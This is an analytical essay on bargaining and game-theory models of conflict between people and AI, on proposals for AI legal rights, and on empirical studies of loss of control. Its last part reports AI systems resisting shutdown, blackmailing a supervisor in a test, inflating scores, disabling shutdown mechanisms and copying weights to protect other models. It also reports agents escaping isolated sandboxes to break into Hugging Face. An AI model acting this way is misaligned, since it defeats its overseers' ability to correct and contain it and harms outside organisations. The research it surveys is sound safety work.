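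Goldstein sees the same difficulty in any deal about an AI's right to improve itself. If people allow it, the AI gets stronger and can demand better terms. A deal about an off-switch has the problem in reverse. Suppose an AI has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the stakes, so it won't accept less than 0.4. People offer it 0.45 if it lets them install a switch. Once the switch is in place, the AI's chance of winning drops to 0.1, and people need to offer it only 0.08. An AI that saw this coming would refuse, unless people could bind themselves to keep paying. (The example assumes an AI strong enough to withhold its consent. Developers today don't need a model's consent to shut it down.)

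Goldstein thinks there is no obvious compromise, because a deal that allows limited self-improvement also allows a limited shift in power. But bargaining can handle limited shifts. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If they can trade it in small enough pieces, they never fight. The state that is gaining makes a series of demands, each of which the other is just willing to accept. War becomes possible when one piece, such as a mountain pass, shifts a lot of power at once. When fighting destroys a fixed share d of the stakes, Powell finds that this shift has to be fairly large, at least d / (1 − d), to ensure a war.

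By that standard, the off-switch in the example is too big a concession, because it changes the AI's chance of winning by 40 percentage points and the limit is 25. A switch that covered a quarter of the AI's data centres might be small enough. But control over software may not be divisible in this way. An AI with one server that nobody can reach may be able to copy itself to a thousand others, so covering the last quarter of the data centres could affect its chance of winning more than covering the first three quarters.

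The peaceful outcome in Fearon's model could also be bad for people. If the AI is the side gaining power, people could give up their control through a series of concessions, each too small to be worth fighting over.

### A rising AI that doesn't want more

Rising powers don't always use their strength to demand a larger share. Goldstein mentions power transition theory, in which much depends on whether the rising side is content with the status quo. In the two-round example, people prefer peace as long as the AI will take no more than 0.72 of the second unit, even though it could take 0.84. So peace requires only that the AI want somewhat less than it could get, and that people know this.

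It is difficult to find out whether an AI will demand more later, because one that plans to can behave well for now. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising one shares its interests. The declining state benefits from limited containment of its rival, short of war. This reduces the rival's incentive to fake cooperation, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, that evidence is enough to avert a preventive war even when the power shift is large, and such wars happen only when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible.

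For AI, limited containment could mean keeping a model's permissions narrow and monitoring how it uses them. The result may apply only partly to AI, because it depends on making false cooperation less attractive, and a very patient AI might accept years of restrictions if it expected to be free of them eventually.

### Halting AI before it becomes independent

People can also try to stop the shift without a war. Mohseni models this option over two periods. In the first, people and an AI that still depends on them agree on how to divide resources. People can then keep that deal in place by halting the transition to a more capable, independent AI. If they let the transition continue, the two sides bargain again, usually with the AI in a stronger position.

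People halt if the second deal would give them less than the first. Mohseni calls a halt inefficient if some division of the second-period resources would have left one side better off and neither worse off. An inefficient halt is still the right choice for people if the AI can't commit to that division.

In Mohseni's example, the AI's capability (κ) rises from 2 to 100 between the periods. Mohseni tried 1,681 combinations of later independence and later bargaining power, and the last column of the table gives the percentage in which people would halt wastefully. The human payoffs, which run from 0 to almost 1, follow from the model's formulas.

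| AI's care for people (α) | People's payoff if they halt | Their later payoff if the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power | Wasteful halts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0% |

An AI that cares moderately about people (α = 0.8) leads to more wasteful halts than one that doesn't care about them at all. In the first period, the AI loses little output by sharing resources, so moderate care makes it very generous and gives people more to protect by halting. In the second period, it loses fifty times as much output for each unit it hands over, and moderate care is no longer enough to make it share. Without a halt, people would give up the better first-period deal for one that could be just as bad as an uncaring AI's. The AI stays generous enough in every combination only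 if α is above about 0.995.

The percentages are shares of a grid of assumed futures, so they aren't probabilities. The rise from 65 to 86 per cent depends on a first deal in which an AI with α = 0.8 gives people all the resources. If the first deal gave people only what an uncaring AI would have given them, moderate care would not make halting more attractive in this way.

A wasteful halt gives up some gains but leaves people in control of the AI. It would be worse if they ought to halt it but couldn't, because they relied on it too heavily or because a rival would carry on without them. Mohseni also leaves out the possibility that the AI resists. An AI that expected people to halt it just before it became independent would have a reason to act earlier.

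### Striking first

Striking first can itself shift power. Suppose people and an AI are evenly matched, but whichever side strikes first wins 65 per cent of the time. If fighting destroys a fifth of the stakes (d = 0.2), striking first is worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to either side, and no division of the stakes can give both sides that much. Powell treats this as the same commitment problem, because a side that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

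An AI that acts much faster than people might gain an advantage by striking first, and people who had to respond quickly would make more mistakes. Fearon doubts, however, that a first-strike advantage is often large enough to rule out peace. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, they didn't reason that one side was bound to attack whatever diplomats agreed. An advantage too small to rule out peace still narrows the range of acceptable deals, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

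Saklakov claims that no stable peace is possible with an AI that would lose nothing by confronting people, again because of the fear of a first strike. People would shut it down before it could attack, and an AI that expects this has no reason to cooperate. If the AI would lose by confronting people, trust and cooperation can last.

The claim is slightly too strong when the AI would neither gain nor lose by switching from cooperating to fighting. The AI then has no reason to switch, so mutual trust is still an equilibrium, though a fragile one. If the AI would gain by switching, the argument holds within the model's narrow terms.

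It also assumes common knowledge: each side knows the other's incentives, knows that the other knows, and so on. Without this assumption, an AI that would gain by attacking would still attack people who trusted it by mistake, but peace can also fail with an AI that would lose by attacking, because people may not know that it is peaceful. Suppose people gain 10 by trusting a peaceful AI, lose 100 by trusting one that attacks, and get nothing if they shut it down. They should trust an AI only if the chance that it will attack is below about 9 per cent. If they put the chance at 12 per cent, they shut it down even if it is harmless.

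Saklakov's paper gives reasons to doubt that common knowledge would hold. Saklakov argues that checking an advanced AI's incentives could take an infeasible amount of computing, and concedes that suspicion alone could lead people to strike an aligned AI. The computing results concern the hardest cases, so they don't prove that every AI would be impossible to check. But they make it odd for a theorem to assume that both sides know the AI's incentives.

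In the model, an AI that faces no risk of shutdown has nothing to gain by confronting people, so a believable promise not to shut it down would remove its motive to fight. But by making that promise, people would give up the control they were trying to protect.

### Whether AIs would act as one side

All these models treat AI as a single party that can fight, bargain and make promises. Goldstein describes how separate systems might become such a party. They could begin with labor strikes at companies that use AI workers, then pay for shared research, and later set up police forces to protect one another and taxes to fund them. Large AI-run companies could take a similar path. Even without forming a government, AI systems could fight something like a guerrilla war inside existing countries, and Goldstein thinks weak states would be most at risk.

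Each of these steps requires AI systems to trust one another, but they would face commitment problems among themselves. Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members can't coordinate. Goldstein suggests making coordination harder for AI systems by building them to think in very different ways or by giving them ties to particular countries. Copies of one model would probably coordinate more easily than systems from rival developers.

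AI systems that are divided are less likely to win a conflict, but harder to make peace with, because a deal with one system doesn't bind the others. Saklakov conjectures that a single AI with something to gain from seizing power could draw everyone else into a conflict, though nobody has proved this even in a simple model.

The AI model that makes a promise this year may not be the one with the power to break it in three years, because its developer will have replaced it. States also change leaders, but a successor model could have different goals and no stake in keeping its predecessor's promise. Mohseni's halting example avoids this problem by assuming that the AI has the same level of care in both periods.

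### Keeping a war limited

A further commitment problem arises once fighting has begun. Both sides may prefer a limited war to a total one, in which each tries to disable the other completely, but neither wants to hold back alone. Goldstein uses these payoffs, with the AI's listed second:

| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People fight a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
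| People fight a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each side does best by matching the other. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same.

Schelling argued that focal points, solutions that stand out to everyone without discussion, help countries settle on limits. If several people can win a prize by all choosing the same positive number without talking, most choose 1. In war, a coastline, a border or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point. Each side expects the other to stop there, and crossing the line sends an unmistakable signal. Such lines work best when both sides have something similar to lose, as when each country spares the other's cities in the hope of protecting its own.

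Goldstein argues that many of these lines would be missing in a war with AI. An AI may have no civilians, since any copy could fight, and no cities or farmland for us to spare in return for it sparing ours. Its data centres may stand inside human cities, so attacking them would kill many people. Biological weapons wouldn't harm software, so an AI would have one less reason not to use them. Even tit for tat, the strategy of treating others as they have treated you, requires each side to have actions that count as equivalent to the other's.

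Fearon is sceptical that coordination of this kind can fully explain a war, because two sides who both want restraint could talk. People and language models can talk, and the models have been trained on human writing, so they would have learned the limits people usually observe. But learning a convention doesn't give an AI a reason to keep it. Both sides would need something worth protecting, and the power grid is a plausible candidate as long as hospitals and data centres depend on it.

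Goldstein proposes ways to create what is missing. Developers could keep military AI clearly separate from civilian AI. Governments could publish a price list that matches each human city to a computing cluster, an idea adapted from a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard. They could also give AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that there would be a border to fight over. But having their own territory would make AI systems less dependent on people and harder to switch off, which seems a serious drawback to accept for a clearer border.

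### Slower growth and early promises

Goldstein recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting the use of AI to improve AI, to make preventive war less likely. A cap could also benefit the AI. Fearon observes that a rising state may gain by limiting its own strength, because it can then avoid an attack. In the two-round example, an AI that stopped growing at a 65 per cent chance of winning would get 0.72 in the second round, more than twice the 0.32 it would get from a war now. A cap on computing would also be easier to check than a promise about future behaviour.

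But a cap has to last, and enforcing it takes resources every year. Powell shows that this burden can cause a war even if power never shifts. Suppose there are 100 points of resources and an AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war. A peaceful deal leaves people 90 points, but they must use 20 of them to guard against the AI, so they keep 70. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, people could expect 72 points from fighting (0.9 × 80), slightly more than from peace. In 1953, President Eisenhower similarly worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship.

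Mohseni recommends that, before AI becomes independent, people build mechanisms that commit it to future terms. In the halting model, people never halt wastefully if the AI can commit in the first period to a division for the second. Because the terms of this commitment must be negotiated, people will get better ones while they can still stop the transition.

Enforcing the commitment is harder than agreeing on it. If the AI in the two-round example had promised people half of the second unit, it would gain 0.34 by breaking its word and taking 0.84. To deter this, a penalty would have to exceed 0.34 and work against an AI that by then had an 80 per cent chance of winning a war. Mohseni warns that the AI might also outthink whatever enforces the agreement. An automatic penalty could work even if people were reluctant to carry out a threat that would hurt them too, but it could also go off by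 mistake, and the AI would have years to look for a way to disable it.

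## Whether trade and legal rights could keep the peace

A promise not to fight is hard to enforce, because the winner of a war has nobody left to answer to. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein propose a way to keep the peace without such a promise. They would give advanced AI systems rights that companies already have, to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They think this would make people safer, whether or not AI deserves these rights, because an AI that can earn what it wants has less reason to fight for it.

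### The game under current law

Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. The company can retrain or delete it, and the courts and police will take the company's side. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI can't pursue its other goals in its spare time, because the company owns all its time and everything it earns.

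Salib and Goldstein give each side two moves. To attack is to try to disempower the other side permanently, which for people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. To ignore is to get on with one's own goals. People's payoffs come first:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People ignore the AI | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

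If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is better for people either way, and the same is true for the AI. This is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

The result depends on a surprise attack bringing more than peace does. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 2,500, perhaps because the victim could still do great damage, peace would be stable as long as each side expected it. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation might look like this. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to escape. That makes it a demanding test of their remedy, but it doesn't show that people and AI would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

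Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, since an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might work better, even on its own. In the paper's example, people still make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that its payoff is 1,500 and theirs is 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and people prefer using it to leaving it alone.

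But this peace is fragile, because every unit the AI gains comes out of people's share. If a one-sided attack brings the attacker 3,999 instead of 5,000, people must give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it fighting. That leaves them with less than the 3,000 they would get if both sides left each other alone, so no transfer satisfies both sides. People would also be tempted to revoke the right whenever it became a burden.

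### How contracts change the game

Ordinary contracts are small enough for a court to enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without contract law, the buyer does best by taking the design and withholding the computing time, so the AI doesn't deliver and each side gets a payoff of 1. If a court will enforce the contract, both sides keep it and each gets a payoff of 3. The AI also needs property rights, so that its owner can't confiscate its earnings, and the right to sue, so that people can't get better terms by threatening to destroy it.

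One trade gives each side a payoff of 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But people and AI can trade repeatedly, while a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both would keep the peace out of self-interest.

They leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. That isn't so for an impatient AI. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later one is worth β times the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − β). With β = 0.99, the total never exceeds 300, however many trades there are, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. Trade is worth more than that only if β is above 0.9994. An AI that trades thousands of times a day could easily be that patient from one trade to the next, but β also has to reflect the chance that trade will stop because people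 have nothing left to sell.

The model also treats an attack as cancelling everything the attacker has earned so far. A real AI could make 1,667 trades, keep the proceeds and then gain another 5,000 by attacking. Its choice should depend on how much trade lies ahead, so a long record of peaceful trade does not in itself give it a reason to stay peaceful.

Even when future trade is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and argue that the larger rewards favour trade. How strongly they do so depends on their size. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, a side should choose it only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure that the other won't attack. The required probability falls to 50 per cent at 6,000 and to about 17 per cent at 10,000.

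This need for confidence is one reason they want to grant the rights early, before AI is dangerous. People would then be giving up profits they could have kept, which is more believable than a promise. AI would get the rights only once it could use them to its own benefit, and some systems clearly can't yet. For example, one customer talked a company's chatbot into an 80 per cent discount on an £8,000 order.

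Salib and Goldstein doubt that the value of trade would lead people and AI to cooperate without a change in the law. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract while the law treats the AI as property, and few companies would open a bank account for a model they had retired.

### AI that needs nothing from people

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to the same middle range of AI power as Goldstein's bargaining model. They expect rights to make little difference if an AI is weaker than that and none if it is stronger, in which case, they write, "we are dead either way." As Mohseni's model shows, trade alone protects people only while an AI would lose enough by doing without them.

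They expect the middle range to last a long time because of comparative advantage. Smith recognised that this argument fails if the AI is short of something people also need, such as energy. But people can live without advanced chips, so an AI that is short of chips might pay people to look after its servers and save every chip for its own work.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI could solve its energy shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips would be the scarce resource. That could happen, but chip factories and data centres also need land and electricity. An AI seeking ever more chips might soon compete with people for energy again.

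### Whether lawful gain beats takeover

Barnett also expects trade to be more attractive than war, even to an AI whose values are nothing like ours. In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett points out that a takeover can be easy but still not worthwhile. For example, an AI might calculate that taking over the world would leave it with one fewer paperclip than acting lawfully. Barnett also expects any big war to be between mixed groups of people and AIs. People already live among others who don't share their values, most of whom never try to seize everything.

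The bargaining model supports the point about easy takeovers. If an AI is almost certain to win and fighting would destroy little, as in the earlier example, going to war is worth about 98 per cent of what is at stake. The AI prefers peace only if it expects to get more than that by lawful means. If other AIs would fight to protect people, its chances of winning would be lower and it would accept less, so much depends on which side they would take.

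Barnett thinks that if AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution arrives this century, there is about a 5 per cent chance that misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction, and it is "highly likely" that people will at some point trade with AIs that don't fully share their values. One critic, who accepts for the sake of argument that an AI would rather negotiate than fight, takes these views to imply at least a 5 to 10 per cent chance that negotiation fails to preserve humanity, and asks why anyone would hurry to take that risk. These figures are personal judgements.

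The two also disagree about how good a settlement would be. Barnett has suggested that people could live well on a very small share of a much richer world. The critic replies that farming alone uses about a third of the world's land, and that an AI planning to expand into space would want resources most urgently at the start, when they are scarcest. The usual causes of war between rational parties include misjudged strength and promises that can't be trusted. Barnett sees no good reason to expect the usual causes to apply to people and AI, but there is plenty of reason to expect both of these.

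The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises a different objection in the comments on Barnett's essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He argues that a negotiated settlement can be extortion. For example, an AI that could profit from releasing a pandemic might offer not to if people double its wealth. Both sides would prefer this deal to the pandemic, but the AI could make a bigger demand five minutes later. Barnett answers that AI would create so much wealth that people would still be better off than if it had never existed. But people could prefer a deal to war and still end up worse off than if AI had never existed.

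### Whether freedom would make AI honest

Barnett's main argument in *Consider granting AIs freedom* is that freedom would give AIs less reason to deceive people. An AI whose owner can retrain it at any moment has a reason to hide any goal the owner would dislike. If it could own property and pursue such a goal openly, for example by buying paperclips, it would have less to hide, and it could lose its freedom by cheating. Barnett would also keep some controls.

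Byrnes replies that an AI will look for ways around any rule that keeps it from something it wants. An AI that isn't allowed to own property may try to get some secretly, and one that is allowed to own property but not to start a pandemic may look for a way to start one secretly if it would benefit. Byrnes thinks people seldom look for such plans because nearly everyone cares deeply about what others think, and he doesn't expect AI to share this trait. Barnett thinks people learned most of their social rules because the rules worked, and that a capable AI would therefore adopt similar ones.

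AIs with legal rights would no longer have a reason to lie about things the law now permitted, such as keeping their earnings, but they would still have a reason to lie about what it banned, including the most dangerous acts. Barnett believes the vast majority of possible AIs could pursue their goals well enough within the law, but nobody knows how far this would hold for the ones companies build.

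Buck Shlegeris, who works on methods for controlling untrusted AI, would pay AIs for their work while keeping strict security, as banks do with their tellers. Barnett objects that an AI can't count on being paid unless the law protects its property. If aliens created a person in a laboratory and planned to freeze them for admitting disagreement, that person might not be reassured by a promise to thaw them later and pay them for their honesty. Shlegeris agrees that legal enforcement would reduce the risk of a broken promise, but thinks every deal would still carry some risk because a government can also take legal rights away.

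### Whether trade prevents war

Salib and Goldstein support their argument with research on human conflicts. A 1999 survey by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace.

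A two-to-one split among studies still leaves a lot of disagreement. Peace also makes trade easier, so a correlation between them overstates how much trade prevents war. The randomised trial avoids this problem, but it measured votes rather than war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914 and still went to war.

Cases with a large gap in power seem more relevant to AI and are less encouraging. European settlers in the Americas could buy land cheaply with manufactured goods, yet they often took it by conquest. Salib and Goldstein themselves describe how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners became reluctant to do business in Portugal, and the king could do little about it. The Inquisition gained at the country's expense. Trade therefore may not protect the weaker partner when a powerful group can profit by robbing it, even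 if everyone else would rather keep trading.

### Who would enforce an AI's contracts

A human court can make an AI pay only while people, or AIs that side with them, are strong enough to enforce the judgment. The economist Robin Hanson nevertheless thinks law is people's best protection. His *Prefer Law to Values* compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to move to. You would want a country where you could prosper without being robbed, and you wouldn't choose it by surveying its people's values. Once robots far surpassed us, he argues, we would be like people retiring abroad, with few skills to sell but able to live on our savings if the locals respected property.

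Hanson wants the robots to use the same law among themselves as they use with us, so that they couldn't easily remove our legal protections while keeping their own. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that values matter, but worrying about them distracts people from more useful steps, such as living among the robots and sharing institutions with them.

The essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why much stronger agents might keep laws that protect weaker ones. Law works because a large group has committed to siding with the victim whenever a smaller group attacks someone. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to win over most of that large group, and each person they approach might report them. Those who join also have to worry that they will be in the next minority to be robbed. Neither reason depends on kindness, so people could be safe among many powerful AIs that uphold the law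 out of self-interest.

By the same reasoning, the law fails if one AI is stronger than everyone else combined. It is also in danger if a sharp line separates people from AIs, because AIs could then rob people without fearing for themselves. The essay calls separate laws for the two groups a terrible idea.

Salib and Goldstein advise against giving AIs broad rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves, and they would add special duties. Each limit is sensible on its own. For instance, an AI can copy itself as easily as a person copies a file, so a right to reproduce could soon leave people vastly outnumbered. But together these limits would mark AIs as a separate legal class. Removing them would make that separation less clear, but it would also remove safeguards that people may need while AI is growing stronger.

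Byrnes expects that selfish and capable AIs could agree among themselves to take what people own. Barnett suggests that they would hold back because today's AIs will one day be the weaker ones, and will want a norm that protects the weak. This gives an AI a good reason to uphold the norm if it expects to live alongside its successors, but much less reason if it expects its developer to delete it or if it can keep upgrading itself.

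### Whether rights would speed the growth of AI power

An AI with property could buy chips, research, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein take this risk seriously but think rights would reduce the danger overall. In their view, rights would increase it only if an AI in the middle range used them to become so strong that it neither feared nor needed people.

Proponents of giving AIs legal rights would also impose duties to keep them from gaining ungovernable power. An AI would not be allowed to improve itself without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and it might have to keep records of how it used its computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI gain such power, even if the breach had done no harm yet. People would also keep some means of hurting an AI that attacked them. An off-switch that worked only some of the time could be enough,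 as could a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips.

The claim that rights wouldn't make war more likely comes from the first game, in which war is practically certain without them. Suppose people would win half of all wars fought now, but none fought after AI had grown rich. If war is certain without rights, people lose half the time, so granting rights improves their chances if it keeps the peace more than half the time. If the chance of war without rights is only 20 per cent, people lose 10 per cent of the time, so rights have to keep the peace more than 90 per cent of the time to improve their chances. Someone who expects developers to keep control of moderately capable AI can therefore accept the proposal's claims about trade and still reject it.

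Salib and Goldstein add that people could withdraw the rights if AIs did something frightening, such as attempting a takeover. Being able to withdraw the rights lowers the risk of granting them too early, but it also gives an AI less reason to rely on them.

### Whether a peaceful handover is still a loss of control

Suppose AIs earn money lawfully for thirty years, until they own most of the world's farmland and power stations. Barnett compares such changes to immigration, which can make natives richer even as it reduces their share of power, rather than to an invasion.

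Loss of control is defined by whether anyone can still control the AI systems, regardless of how the systems acquired their property. An AI that pays its fines and obeys court orders is under control in roughly the way a company is, even if no owner can delete it. But if the AIs could ignore the courts, or people could change the law only by going without food and electricity, that control would be gone. This would be passive loss of control if no AI had resisted. Granting AIs rights immediately removes one form of control, the owner's power to shut an AI down at will, and relies on the law to replace it.

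Obeying the law may also be too low a standard for AIs. A reply to Barnett under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes a scenario in which AIs successfully lobby for the right to build self-copying factories on the sea floor. The factories' waste heat then boils the oceans. Shlegeris would still fear AIs that were certain never to break the law, but would worry much less if they were also certain never to lie.

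### Peace while leverage lasts

A peace that depends on trade can be worth having even if it won't last. Carlsmith hopes that, before stronger AIs arrive, AIs too weak to take over easily will do valuable work on alignment, cybersecurity and coordination, which they could hardly do during a war. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that such AIs would care much about anything people offered, and expects them to choose plans that look harmless but shift the balance of power in their favour.

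Who gains from the delay depends on what each side does with its earnings. If an AI puts all its income into chips while people spend theirs on comfort, people will be in a weaker position when trade ends than when it began. They would do better to spend some of their income on defences and on staying useful to AI. Their bargaining position is also strongest at the start. People own nearly all the world's computers today, so an AI that wanted some for its own purposes would have to accept conditions, such as open records of what it does with them. It would have much less reason to agree once it had computers of its own.

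## What tests and real incidents show

The bargaining models treat an AI as a party with goals that it might hide, fight for or trade for. Researchers have tested whether real systems behave this way. There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. Since the summer of 2026, several developers have found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

### How good the experiments are

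Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of the abilities and tendencies that an AI would need to escape human control. Three of them rated each study separately on three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote:

- construct validity, which is whether the test measures what it is meant to measure;
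- content validity, which is whether it covers all the important aspects of that property;
- external validity, which is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

A study that fails on any of the three is rated "speculative". If a study mostly warrants caution, the property it bears on is rated "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the study found evidence against it. If the study is mostly sound, the rating uses "highly" instead of "weakly". Some studies bear on several properties, so there are 25 ratings in all.

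| Property | What it means | Ratings for | Ratings against | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic deception | Misleading people in order to reach a goal | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Planning and acting without step-by-step direction | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
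| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making copies of itself and keeping them running | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |

Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of losing control, so a weak grade doesn't mean the risk is low. The grade also doesn't rise with the number of studies. Strategic deception, with seven ratings, gets the same grade as goal misgeneralisation, with one.

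The verdict on situational awareness was close. The soundest study in the review concluded against it, and its rating was the only one of the 25 to include the word "highly". Stricter scoring would change the overall verdict to "highly implausible", while more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". Situational awareness is difficult to judge because a model that recognises a test may only be remembering it from its training data. Of the two studies on replication, one found signs of the ability and the other found that models fell short on the steps it requires. Neither showed a model sustaining itself without human help in realistic conditions.

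No study scored well on external validity. Perhaps no study of the most dangerous abilities ever will, since nobody can responsibly let a model try to escape for real. The evidence was weak even though Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results.

The review covers only models released up to mid-2025 and leaves out passive loss of control. Its assessment of situational awareness already looks dated, because Bengio and colleagues found in the February 2026 safety report that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

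### Models that keep working after a shutdown notice

Shutdown experiments are the most direct test of whether an AI would resist control. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the most comprehensive one, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran on 13 leading models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. Schlatter's team counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

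The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Instructing them to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophes from this. The models weren't doing anything harmful, so the test doesn't show whether they would resist if continuing would hurt people. It was one study of one task. Once the instructions mentioned shutdown, most of the resistance came from a single model. And clearer instructions can eliminate the resistance.

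The last point comes from Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), which reports a similar test on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used a stricter measure that counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even looking around the file system first.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
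| To allow shutdown if a notice appeared | 84% |
| That shutdown took priority over the maths, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

When the notice came after the maths was finished, the model also complied every time. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was trying to complete what it treated as its main task. The reasoning often mentioned that the notice might be a trick or part of the puzzle. The researchers concluded that conflicting instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for survival.

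This is good evidence that the models don't value survival as an end in itself. It is weaker evidence against the argument from instrumental goals, which doesn't require such a drive. Gemini tried to stay on because it couldn't finish the maths once it was off, as in Russell's coffee example. One commenter on the experiment similarly objects that the models do reason this way but currently give more weight to explicit instructions. A reply under the same post distinguishes protecting one task from a general habit of self-protection, and says the experiment gives no evidence of the habit.

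Both readings fit the data, but they differ on what to expect from future models, particularly on whether those models will keep following instructions when there is a conflict. Clear instructions also help only if someone foresees the conflict and writes them. A test with no failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, or about 3,000 failures in a million such shutdowns.

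### Blackmail and protecting other models

In the best-known experiment on self-preservation, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to invented emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor meant to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The researchers tested 16 models in such scenarios. Uuk and colleagues point out that the design made harmful action the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal, so the test may have measured problem-solving or role-play.

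A later result supports this suspicion. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind researchers traced much of this behaviour to prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Without such language, scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared. Companies rarely use it in their prompts.

Kahn mainly discusses an experiment by computer scientists at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, led by Dawn Song. They told seven models to evaluate another AI or manage the server that held its weights, the numbers that make up a model. If a model did its job honestly, the other AI would be shut down. Nobody asked the models to prevent the shutdown, and they learned of their past dealings with the other AI from documents they came across during the task.

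All seven models protected the other AI to some degree. Some inflated its scores, some disabled its shutdown mechanism and some copied its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had previously worked well with the other AI, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when another AI was present, in 31 per cent of trials compared with 1 per cent when it was alone.

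Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly and called the shutdown unethical. Open refusal is also a failure to follow instructions, but it is much less dangerous because the operator knows about it and can do the job another way.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* concludes that models can pursue goals nobody assigned, and that these can override the user's. If so, confusing instructions can't fully explain the behavior. The researchers don't know why it happens. The models may have been playing a role, copying patterns from their training data or applying a lesson about avoiding harm too broadly, or they may have a real motive to preserve other AIs. When other researchers replaced the AI being protected with a human employee who faced dismissal, the four models they tested protected the employee about as much. This makes special loyalty between AIs a less likely explanation.

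### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models ran as thousands of agents, each on an isolated virtual computer. Many agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

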